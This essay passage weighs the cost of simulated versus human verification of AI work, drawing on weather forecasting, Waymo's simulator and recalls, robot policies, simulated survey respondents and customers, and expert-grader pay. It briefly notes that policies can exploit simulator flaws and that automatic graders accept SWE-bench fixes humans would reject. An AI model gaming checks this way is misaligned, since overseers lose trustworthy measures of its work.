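Some researchers expect the world to be more compressible. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. The latter holds that as models grow and solve more tasks, there are fewer ways to solve them all, so the models converge on the same representation of reality. If so, an agent trained in simulators built by such models should work in the real world without further training.

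*General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper, proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that its choices of action contain enough information to reconstruct that model. An AI that was good enough at running a warehouse would therefore come with a simulation of the warehouse, which may save part of the cost of building one. But it would be unwise to use that simulation to check the AI's own plans, because it would share the AI's blind spots, a problem Catalini and colleagues describe.

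### What a simulation can leave out

Testing a warehouse robot doesn't require simulating the whole planet. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) work out how much of the world a simulation can leave out before the AI being tested could notice, however clever it is. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a brain in a vat receives such convincing signals from a computer that it cannot tell it has no body.

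The analysis starts from the AI's "interface", which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Any set of hidden states that reproduces these probabilities can serve as the simulated world. Two states can merge into one if, whatever the AI does next, they give the same probabilities for the immediate outcome and the same probabilities of moving into each group of merged states. The second condition ensures that no difference between them shows up later.

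A warehouse with 20 identical lamps, each either working or broken, has 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million. If the robot has no light sensor and the lamps affect nothing else, the simulation can treat all of these as a single state. If the robot has a sensor for total brightness, the simulation needs 21 states, one for each possible number of working lamps, as long as every lamp is equally likely to fail. If one lamp tends to fail sooner, the simulation has to track it separately and needs 40 states.

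Merging states doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. A state that matches no other state can still be redundant if its probabilities are a mixture of those of several others. Rosas and colleagues show that this redundancy can always be removed if the model's calculations may use negative "probabilities". Such a model still gives the correct odds for every outcome, but it can't simulate a single course of events from one hidden state to the next, so an inspector can't use it to trace the steps that led to an accident.

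The most compact simulation in the paper is also the hardest to interpret. Other designs give up some compactness for a particular purpose. One groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions, and Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest model that uses only information from the past. It is also the most an AI could learn through its interface. A model can be run backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes only if it meets a further condition.

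This seems to weaken the third premise, since the size of a simulation depends on the AI's contact with the world rather than on the size of the world. It is unclear how much this would reduce the cost of a real test. Rosas and colleagues count states, not dollars or hours of computing, and they consider only simulations that reproduce the interface exactly, leaving approximate ones to future work. Whoever builds the simulation also has to know which differences don't matter before leaving them out.

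A simulation used to check whether an AI's work is acceptable has to reproduce every outcome that matters to anyone affected, which can make it much larger than one that covers only what the AI observes. For example, a robot that parks in front of a fire exit may receive no signal that anything is wrong, so a simulation that preserves only the robot's experience can omit the exit, even though the buyer would want it included.

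### Why steep costs may not matter

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to writers who argue that hard problems require so much computation that AI will not become very powerful. One of them, Ramez Naam, used protein folding as an example, because some versions of the problem become exponentially harder for longer proteins. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of many proteins by learning from known examples, without simulating how they fold. Designers of new proteins still test them in a laboratory.

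Gwern first replies that theorems about hard problems usually describe the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities can in principle take an astronomically long time, yet computers have found the exact answer for a list of 85,900. This is a good reason not to infer from a theorem that a delivery schedule is impossible to check. But halving the grid spacing still multiplies the computation by sixteen for every run of that kind of model, and avoiding that increase takes a different method.

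Approximations are often enough, too. By 2007, a computer had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. For the supermarket, a rough simulation that takes little compute could be worth more than a precise one. But approximations may not be enough for rare disasters, because a model could predict the average load on a bridge to within 1% and still miss a weld that is about to fail.

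Gwern also points out that the theory leaves out constant factors, such as faster chips and better code, which can improve performance by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold improvement would help the supermarket as much as twenty years of falling computing prices, but it would add only two and a half days to the forecast in the chaotic weather example.

Gwern's most useful point for physical work is that people can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can guide it with painted lines or barcodes on the floor. The owner then doesn't need a better simulation or a worker to watch the robot. This works best on private property. It is harder on public streets, where a city can't tag every cyclist, and it doesn't help with predicting the weather, because nobody can make the atmosphere less turbulent.

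The essay is about how powerful AI can become, not whether anyone can check its work cheaply. Gwern concludes that complexity theory offers little guidance without a detailed analysis of performance, resources and consequences. The claim that simulation costs too much needs the same kind of analysis, so figures for particular systems are more informative than general arguments.

### Weather forecasts

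Some of the best figures come from weather forecasting. Since July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run the AIFS ensemble, a simulator trained on past weather, alongside its physics-based one. The AIFS ensemble produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time. ECMWF reports that it generates forecasts more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

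Part of that saving comes from a coarser grid. According to ECMWF, the learned ensemble launched with a grid spacing of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based one. By the arithmetic above, a physics model with boxes 3.4 times as wide would need about 40 times less computation, assuming the same number of vertical layers. The learned system was still up to 20% better than the physics-based one on measures that included surface temperature. ECMWF later reported improvements of up to 25%, but worse results for temperature high in the atmosphere.

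The usual worry about learned simulators is that they will fail in conditions unlike those they trained on. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on land temperatures in 2022. It compared two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's physics ensemble, both uncorrected and corrected by a standard statistical method. It defined a heat record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

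| | Physics | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error three days ahead, compared with physics | – | −14% | −17% | −25% |
| Error in the forecast chance of a record, three days ahead | – | −14% | −21% | −24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The physics ensemble missed about four in ten heat records, meaning that none of its forecasts was hot enough. The learned ensembles missed far fewer. Their advantage in forecasting extreme heat shrank from about 30% at 12 hours ahead to between 14% and 18% at five days. WeatherGen did worse than the physics ensemble in parts of Central Africa and South America.

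A simple adjustment based on past errors removed most of the physics ensemble's misses without a finer grid. Much of the error therefore came from a bias that past weather data could correct, rather than from too little computing. However, the adjustment went too far, and the corrected ensemble predicted record-breaking weather more often than it occurred.

Physics models have done better in other tests. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models that each give a single forecast with ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, using 708 starting times in 2022. The physics model tended to do best when only occasions with a record were counted, but the learned models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms.

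The supermarket's formula helps to explain the disagreement. The learned models mostly erred by missing extremes, like a check that lets bad batches through (a low d). The physics model mostly erred by raising false alarms, like a check that rejects good batches (a high f). A hospital preparing for a heatwave may prefer false alarms to missed heatwaves, while a farmer who would have to harvest early may not. Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair to models that give a single forecast, because they are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusts for such differences and finds that learned models carried more information about extremes in most settings.

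So in weather forecasting, the cost of simulation fell by as much as many years of cheaper chips would have cut it, and accuracy improved on most measures. The learned system still depends on a physics-based model, which is combined with new observations to produce its starting conditions. The researchers also had to check every forecast against the actual weather, using ECMWF's best estimate of it, ground stations and weather balloons.

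A three-day weather forecast can be checked against measurements after three days, without human judgment. Decades of such measurements made the learned weather simulators possible. A company with a new kind of machine or factory has no comparable data to train a simulator on.

### Simulated and real driving

Road tests are a slow way to find rare failures. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, and a major software change makes some of that record less relevant. An engineer also can't estimate such a low death rate by watching a few drives.

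Simulation is therefore attractive even if it is expensive. Waymo (2026) describes a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, as part of a testing system in which its software has driven billions of virtual miles. The simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a vast collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. Waymo trained the model further to produce camera images and distance measurements like those from lidar, the laser sensors on its cars.

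Waymo's new model lets engineers rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or add a tornado or an elephant by describing it in words. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. Older methods rebuild a scene from recordings, and the picture breaks up when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo reports that the new model avoids this. Longer scenes are still harder to compute and to keep stable. Waymo says a more efficient version reduces the cost "dramatically", but its announcement gives no prices or figures for how often simulated and real drives ended the same way.

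Those last figures matter because of how simulated results turn into an estimate of risk:

failures per mile = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs per mile × chance that the car fails in it).

A simulator can estimate how often a self-driving car would fail in a given situation, but data from real driving is needed to estimate how often that situation occurs. If a situation comes up once in a million miles and the car fails in 1% of simulated attempts, the estimate is one failure per 100 million miles. If the car would actually fail 10% of the time, the true rate is one per 10 million. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of.

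One simulated scene in Waymo's announcement showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. About two months later, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The incident doesn't show that the simulator failed, because the filing doesn't mention simulation and a quiet cul-de-sac is a different test from a faster road.

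Waymo's first response was the kind Gwern describes. On the same day, it stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Waymo lost some business as a result, but it didn't need to get better at predicting how a car behaves in deep water.

Other faults have lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo said all the cars had the corrected software by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining a year later whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date.

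Waymo's cars have also had repeated trouble with roadworks. In 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, it issued two more recalls, one because cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because they failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. They covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

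Recalls can't be used to calculate the simulator's d because they show only the faults that the checks missed. The simulator may have prevented hundreds of faults for each one that reached the road. But faults kept appearing on the road after billions of simulated miles, and people Waymo didn't employ supplied some of the information about them. According to a report in the Oregon Legislature's files, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded five violations after Waymo had told it that the software updates were in place. The district was checking Waymo's work for its own reasons, as the supermarket's shoppers check its prices.

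### Robots and the sim-to-real gap

Robot arms are easier to test than cars, because a failed attempt usually does little damage, such as dropping a cup. But the tests take a lot of labour. Suppose a factory is comparing two robot policies (the programs that turn camera images into movements), one that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 80%. Telling them apart reliably takes about 290 attempts with each. At five minutes per attempt, including the time for someone to put the objects back, the comparison takes about 48 hours.

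A learned simulator can do much of this work. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind adapted Veo, a video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see as it moved. They ran eight versions of a policy in the simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 attempts on real robots across five tasks. The simulator could predict which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds.

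A correct ranking is enough for choosing a policy but not for deciding whether to use it. If a simulator overstates every policy's success rate by 15 percentage points, the best policy still ranks first, but the factory may install a robot expecting it to succeed 95% of the time when it actually succeeds 80% of the time. In the supermarket's formula, this is like choosing the best supplier of batches but using the wrong value of p.

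Searching for good results in a simulator widens the sim-to-real gap. Suppose 100 policies all succeed 70% of the time in reality, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but typically off by 5 points in either direction. The policy with the best simulated score will appear to succeed about 82% of the time, because it is the one the simulator overestimates most. Training a policy inside the simulator is a far longer search of the same kind, and it can find movements that work only because of a flaw in the simulated physics.

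The remedy is to test the winning policy again on a real robot. About 200 attempts, taking 17 hours, would be enough to tell a 70% success rate from an 82% one. Testing all 100 policies this way would take 20,000 attempts and almost 1,700 hours, so the simulator would save 99% of the real testing in this example. Making the simulator cheaper to run would not remove the remaining 17 hours, because the factory needs the real test to measure the simulator's error.

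## What it costs to simulate people, firms and markets

Scientists have equations for how air and robot arms move, but not for how shoppers behave. To simulate its customers, the supermarket chain has to know what they want and what they would do at prices they have never seen. If that information is missing, cheaper computing wouldn't supply it, and the third premise is wrong about the obstacle. People might not have the information either.

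### Knowledge that nobody holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this point in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He asked how an economy can use knowledge scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and statistical offices never collect it.

In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The other buyers don't need to know which happened. The price rises, so they use less tin, and the prices of its substitutes rise in turn. The new price reflects what tin is worth across all its uses, which no single buyer or seller knew beforehand.

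The essay was part of a debate about whether a planning board could replace markets. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without markets for machines and raw materials, planners would have no prices to compare costs with. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a board could set prices itself, then raise them when it saw shortages and lower them when it saw surpluses. By 1967, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

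If each of n goods has a fixed recipe that uses some of the others, working out how much of each to make means solving n equations. The textbook method takes about ⅔n³ steps, so ten times as many goods require a thousand times as much work. For ten million goods, a computer that does 10¹⁵ steps a second would need about eight days. But a loaf of bread has only dozens of inputs, and a program can skip the goods a recipe doesn't use, as Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell pointed out in the 1990s. With 100 inputs per good and 50 rounds of approximation, ten million goods would take about 100 billion steps, which a laptop can do in minutes.

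Choosing the best recipe for each good is harder. In a 2012 essay, the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated that computing time grows roughly with the number of goods to the power of 3.5, so a thousand times as many goods would take about 30 billion times as long. The number of goods also depends on how finely the planner distinguishes them. The supermarket's 20,000 products become 312 million if milk in one shop this week counts as a different good from milk in another shop next week. At that level of detail, computing could be a serious obstacle to an exact plan.

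Hayek's objection would hold even if computers were free and infinitely fast, because someone would still have to enter the recipes and the preferences. Suppose the chain has sold 1,000 packs of a coffee a week at $4 and 800 at $5, and has never tried another price. A straight line through those two points predicts sales of 400 packs at $7. A curve that assumes shoppers always spend the same total on the coffee fits the points equally well and predicts 571. If a pack costs the chain $3, raising the price from $5 to $7 would leave weekly profit at $1,600 if the line is right, and add almost $700 if the curve is right. The chain can find out which is right by selling the coffee at $7 for a while, but not by doing more computing.

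The pricing manager can't settle it by thinking either, unless they know something missing from the till data, such as that a café is about to open next to the largest shop. Local knowledge like this gives people an advantage over a simulation, but only until someone records it. Asking the manager for news once a week takes much less time than having them check every batch.

### Skills that need practice

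*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies Hayek's point to AI. Reed disagrees with the many people who expect that once AI automates AI research, it will soon surpass people at everything without having to leave the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The argument starts from AI's uneven abilities. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Reed infers that models get good at what they practise rather than drawing on a single general ability. In support, he cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer spends about a week on each one to fix one observed failure.

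For most tasks, he continues, the data needed for practice do not exist. The internet holds a huge record of programming, but mostly description and advice about running a company or negotiating. Training a model on that is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Future models might learn far more from each example, but this won't help with tasks that have no examples.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. First, a laboratory cut off from the world can't tell whether its models are really improving. For example, on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from Hayek. People reveal their preferences by acting in a market, so before they act, the data "just don't exist anywhere yet". He concludes that superintelligence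 in most fields won't come until AI is working throughout the economy.

The last reason is weaker than it seems. Forecasters predict tomorrow's weather from records of earlier days, even though it doesn't exist yet either. Experiments can measure how well last year's purchases predict next year's. The argument is most convincing for products and situations unlike any in the records.

It is also an argument about training signals, and someone could accept it without expecting any work to stay with people. Its proposed remedy is to deploy AI widely, which would automate some work immediately and collect data for automating more. Reed mentions another route, in which an AI company builds its own factories and has the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Those jobs would be safe only as long as the company needed the recordings to train its models.

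Hayek's argument that knowledge is dispersed among many people also applies to checking whether a product is acceptable, but there it is as much a reason not to rely on a manager as not to rely on a simulation. It implies that shoppers are better placed to do the checking, and they do it unpaid.

### Progress inside the data centre

Reed says the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds a similar view. In an essay, Patel described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI working across the economy pool what they learn. The essay's main claim was that models don't improve on the job as employees do, and Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to by 2032. The newsletter thezvi quotes the essay at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

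By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a large part of why he changed his mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where persistence and combining known ideas produce results that are easy to measure. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration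 probably came from Anthropic's use of AI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers an objection close to Reed's, that someone still has to define a measure that models can't game and build the data for it. He says AI research already has such measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study he commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through filtering and the addition of synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is evidence against the claim that progress needs data from the wider economy, although the study covered pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text,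 and not practice at particular jobs.

Patel still thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

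Even under the shorter forecast, the acceptance check remains, because none of the measures Patel lists would show what shoppers think of a price list.

### Predictions that change the outcome

People react to forecasts about themselves, unlike the air in a weather forecast. Suppose the supermarket announces how many customers it expects on Saturday morning. Because people avoid crowds, the number who come is 600 minus half the number announced. If the supermarket announces 600, 300 customers come. If it then lowers the forecast to 300, the number who come rises to 450. Only a forecast of 400 comes true.

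Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Finding it takes almost no computing, but the chain must know how strongly people react, which it can learn only by announcing numbers and counting customers. Simulating the price list privately avoids this problem because shoppers never see the forecast, although they and the chain's competitors still see the prices.

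Competitors with capable AI are harder to simulate, because predicting exactly how a rival's pricing system will respond may require running an equivalent system. Suppose five rivals each spend $10 a day on the computing that sets their prices. Simulating all five for 30 days would cost $1,500, and doing it 100 times to estimate the odds of different outcomes would cost $150,000. As computing gets cheaper, the rivals may keep spending $10 a day to run more capable systems, in which case the 100 simulations would still cost $150,000.

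This is the best argument for a lasting limit based on computing, because the amount of computing needed grows as fast as its price falls. In a footnote, Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with a related possibility, that the tasks left to automate may change as AI spreads. Data from before a deployment would then be a poor guide to what comes after.

But a rough model of the rivals may be enough. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without working out the moves. AI rivals could be easier to predict than human ones if most of them use the same few models, since the chain can rent those models too. And a manager can't work out in an afternoon what five pricing systems will do, so the likely alternative to an expensive simulation is again a trial.

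### Language models as survey respondents

A retail chain that can't collect every shopper's preferences can use a language model to simulate them. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real American survey respondents, and its predictions largely matched how those people had voted. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The model reproduced their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This result depended mostly on over 2,000 hours of interviews, which cheaper chips would not have replaced.

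A model that gives realistic answers may still fail to predict the effect of a change, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) notes in its title. For example, the two coffee curves both reproduce past sales perfectly, but at least one mispredicts sales at a new price.

Models have nevertheless done well at predicting the results of survey experiments, in which researchers show people different texts and compare their answers. In a 2024 preprint, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 experiments with more than 100,000 American participants. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so memory can't explain the result. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast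 Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a later version, published in *Nature* in 2026. But reading a short text and answering questions about it is close to what a language model already does, unlike choosing a brand of beans while shopping with two children.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers already use simulated people to test AI customer service agents. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent handles requests such as order returns while another language model plays the customer. Two groups of researchers replaced that model with real people to see what changed.

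Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 tasks with an agent that also served 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all their details at once and rarely got annoyed. Users simulated by GPT-4o were polite in 49% of their messages, compared with 15% for people.

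Zhou and colleagues also scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. In a small trial, a prompt designed to correct the differences from people lowered one model's score from 70.9 to 64.6, making some kinds of behaviour more realistic and others less so.

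In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 18 shopping tasks, both with simulated customers and with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers chose tasks spread evenly from ones the agent always failed with simulated customers to ones it always completed, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

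Simulated and real success rates are close on average but differ for particular kinds of task. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference could be luck, since each simulated rate came from only five attempts. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A firm can correct for an error once it knows the size, but it needs real customers from each group to measure the error for that group.

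An agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate on all 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could mistake a difference that large for an improvement in the agent.

Zhou and colleagues recommend much the same remedy as for robots, which is to compare many agents in simulation and then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Their human participants all used the same agent, so the study can't show whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly.

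### Synthetic offices

AI agents can also practice with simulated people. *Cowork-Gym*, from a team at Alibaba, contains 64,888 artificial work environments with files, tools and a simulated colleague. The colleague may, for example, replace the source spreadsheet after seeing a first draft, so the agent has to redo its analysis.

The team used these environments to train three models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. Their average scores on six benchmarks rose by 8.7, 6.4 and 4.1 points respectively, and 17 of the 18 individual scores improved. The smallest model's pass rate also rose from 15.5% to 24.5% in agent software that the team had not used to collect training data.

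These gains count against the strong claim that simulation can't provide useful practice. Reed could reply that the models had only moved from one set of artificial tasks to another, since none of the six scores comes from work for a real employer. The Alibaba team warns that the collection's size doesn't make it representative. Browser, file and data work dominate, and the collection may leave out whole languages, cultures and types of failure. The team suggests comparing the tasks with those that people do in real workplaces, which again requires information from outside the simulation.

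Producing practice data of this kind is also wasteful. Of 77,729 recorded attempts, only 24,732 passed the team's automatic validity checks. The cost of each usable example therefore includes, on average, more than two failed attempts, as well as the checks, which can be wrong.

### Forecasting against skilled people

Forecasting contests compare AI directly with people who are good at predicting world events. The best of these people are superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI models and human forecasters estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers.

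It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, the institute put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. In July 2026, it announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* cites this result.

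This weakens premise 4, at least where the human check is a forecast. A panel of superforecasters costs far more than a few minutes of computing, and its predictions are no longer clearly better. But checking a decision is different from making a general forecast. A model can predict next month's milk sales by extending a trend, whereas to predict how a new price will change them, it has to compare sales at the old and new prices, and only one of those outcomes will happen. Even a model that matches the best people may not be accurate enough to rely on, since both may be poor at answering the chain's question.

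### Choosing between two options

The chain may be able to choose between two price lists without predicting its sales, because it only needs to rank them correctly, as with the robot policies. Researchers at Amazon have tested this idea on past A/B tests, experiments in which a website shows different versions of something to randomly chosen customers.

Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built 935 simulated customers from real shopping records and had them judge designs from 40 tests. The simulation picked the better design in 75% of the 20 tests that measured clicks and 80% of the 20 that measured subscriptions. It did best when the simulated customers saw both designs together and scored each one. When they scored each design separately, it was right 40% to 45% of the time, no better than guessing.

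Reducing the number of simulated customers to 100 made little difference, but the simulation got worse when a customer's profile was based on fewer than about 20 recorded transactions. Simulating extra customers takes more computing, so these results fit the view that information is scarcer than computing.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 marketing tests, using 1,000 simulated customers per test, each modelled on a real participant. The simulation got the direction right 70% of the time. Always guessing that the new version would win would have been right 57% of the time. Repeating the real experiment would have given the same direction only 69% of the time, because most of the differences were tiny. The simulation also tended to predict improvements, which raised its score because most of the real results were positive. Hut and Masoero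 therefore don't count the 70% as clear evidence that it could tell good versions from bad.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Benomar and colleagues left out tests without a clear result, whereas Hut and Masoero kept them. When Benomar and colleagues applied their method to public ratings of books, jokes and films, it was more accurate when the two items differed more. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared simulated and real rankings across 55 tests on a food platform and found that they matched more closely when the simulation included details of users' daily lives. The data therefore support using simulation to rank options that differ a lot. Mistakes are most common between nearly equal options, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

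A simulation of this quality is less useful for deciding whether to accept work that is usually good. Suppose it costs nothing and correctly judges 78% of the supermarket's good batches and 78% of its bad ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, using the simulation prevents $156 of loss per batch but throws away $99 of good work. That leaves $57, less than the $91 the chain gains from using the manager, after paying for their time.

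The same simulation would be more useful for choosing what to try in the ten test shops. If half of all new pricing ideas are good, ten picked at random would include about five good ones, while ten approved by the simulation would include about eight. The chain would still need to run the trials to find out which eight were good.

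## Human checkers: price, speed and error

In the supermarket example, the pricing manager costs $60 an hour, checks a batch in an hour and catches 80% of the bad ones. All three numbers are invented, and premise 4, that people are the cheaper verifier, depends on the real values. The best-documented prices come from AI developers, who pay experts to grade their models' answers and to write the tests that models train on.

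### What AI developers pay

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Ordinary rates are much lower. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, averaged $110 an hour that month, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). Rates also vary widely between recruiters. On 4 December, one platform advertised a median of $300 an hour and another $24 for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

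An hourly rate is a poor guide to yearly earnings, because a project can end within days. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) includes an account by a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Developers pay professionals for such lists because no automatic test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

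Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. A single training task, with its instructions and automatic grader, usually sells for $200 to $2,000. The simulated workplace where the model does these tasks costs about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website and up to about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. One company estimates that training a model on one task also uses about $2,400 of computing.

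If an expert is paid $1,000 to write a task and a model attempts it 128 times, the expert's work costs less than $8 per graded attempt. The expert writes the grading procedure once, and a computer applies it to every attempt. High pay for experts therefore shows that developers need knowledge they don't have, and is not evidence that people check work more cheaply than machines.

Spending on experts and training environments is large but smaller than spending on computing. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025, and $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain's figures imply that OpenAI spent nine or ten times the planned 2025 amount on research computing that year. *Feeding the machine* roughly estimates that the whole industry spends more than $10 billion a year on training data, but warns that no good statistics exist.

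Mercor's accounts give an idea of how many hours this money buys. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model makers (Weinberg and Hornstein, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same documents (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). At $110 an hour, that pays for about 3.7 million hours, or roughly 3,600 people working full time for those six months. Mercor's chief executive says its network has more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), so most of them must have had very little work from it.

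Nearly all of this money is spent on training signals, so we can infer almost nothing from it about what a supermarket would pay for an acceptance check. That may change, because Mercor has started selling tests of AI agents to ordinary companies and expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

### Rarer experts cost more

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that good human judgement becomes more expensive as AI improves. A test question helps to rank models only if some of them might fail it and others might pass. In their model, the usefulness of a question is

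φ(difficulty − AI capability) × (1 − exposure),

where φ is highest when difficulty and capability are equal, and exposure is the extent to which developers or models have already seen the question or prepared for it. As capability rises, old questions stop being useful and someone has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer and fewer people can write it.

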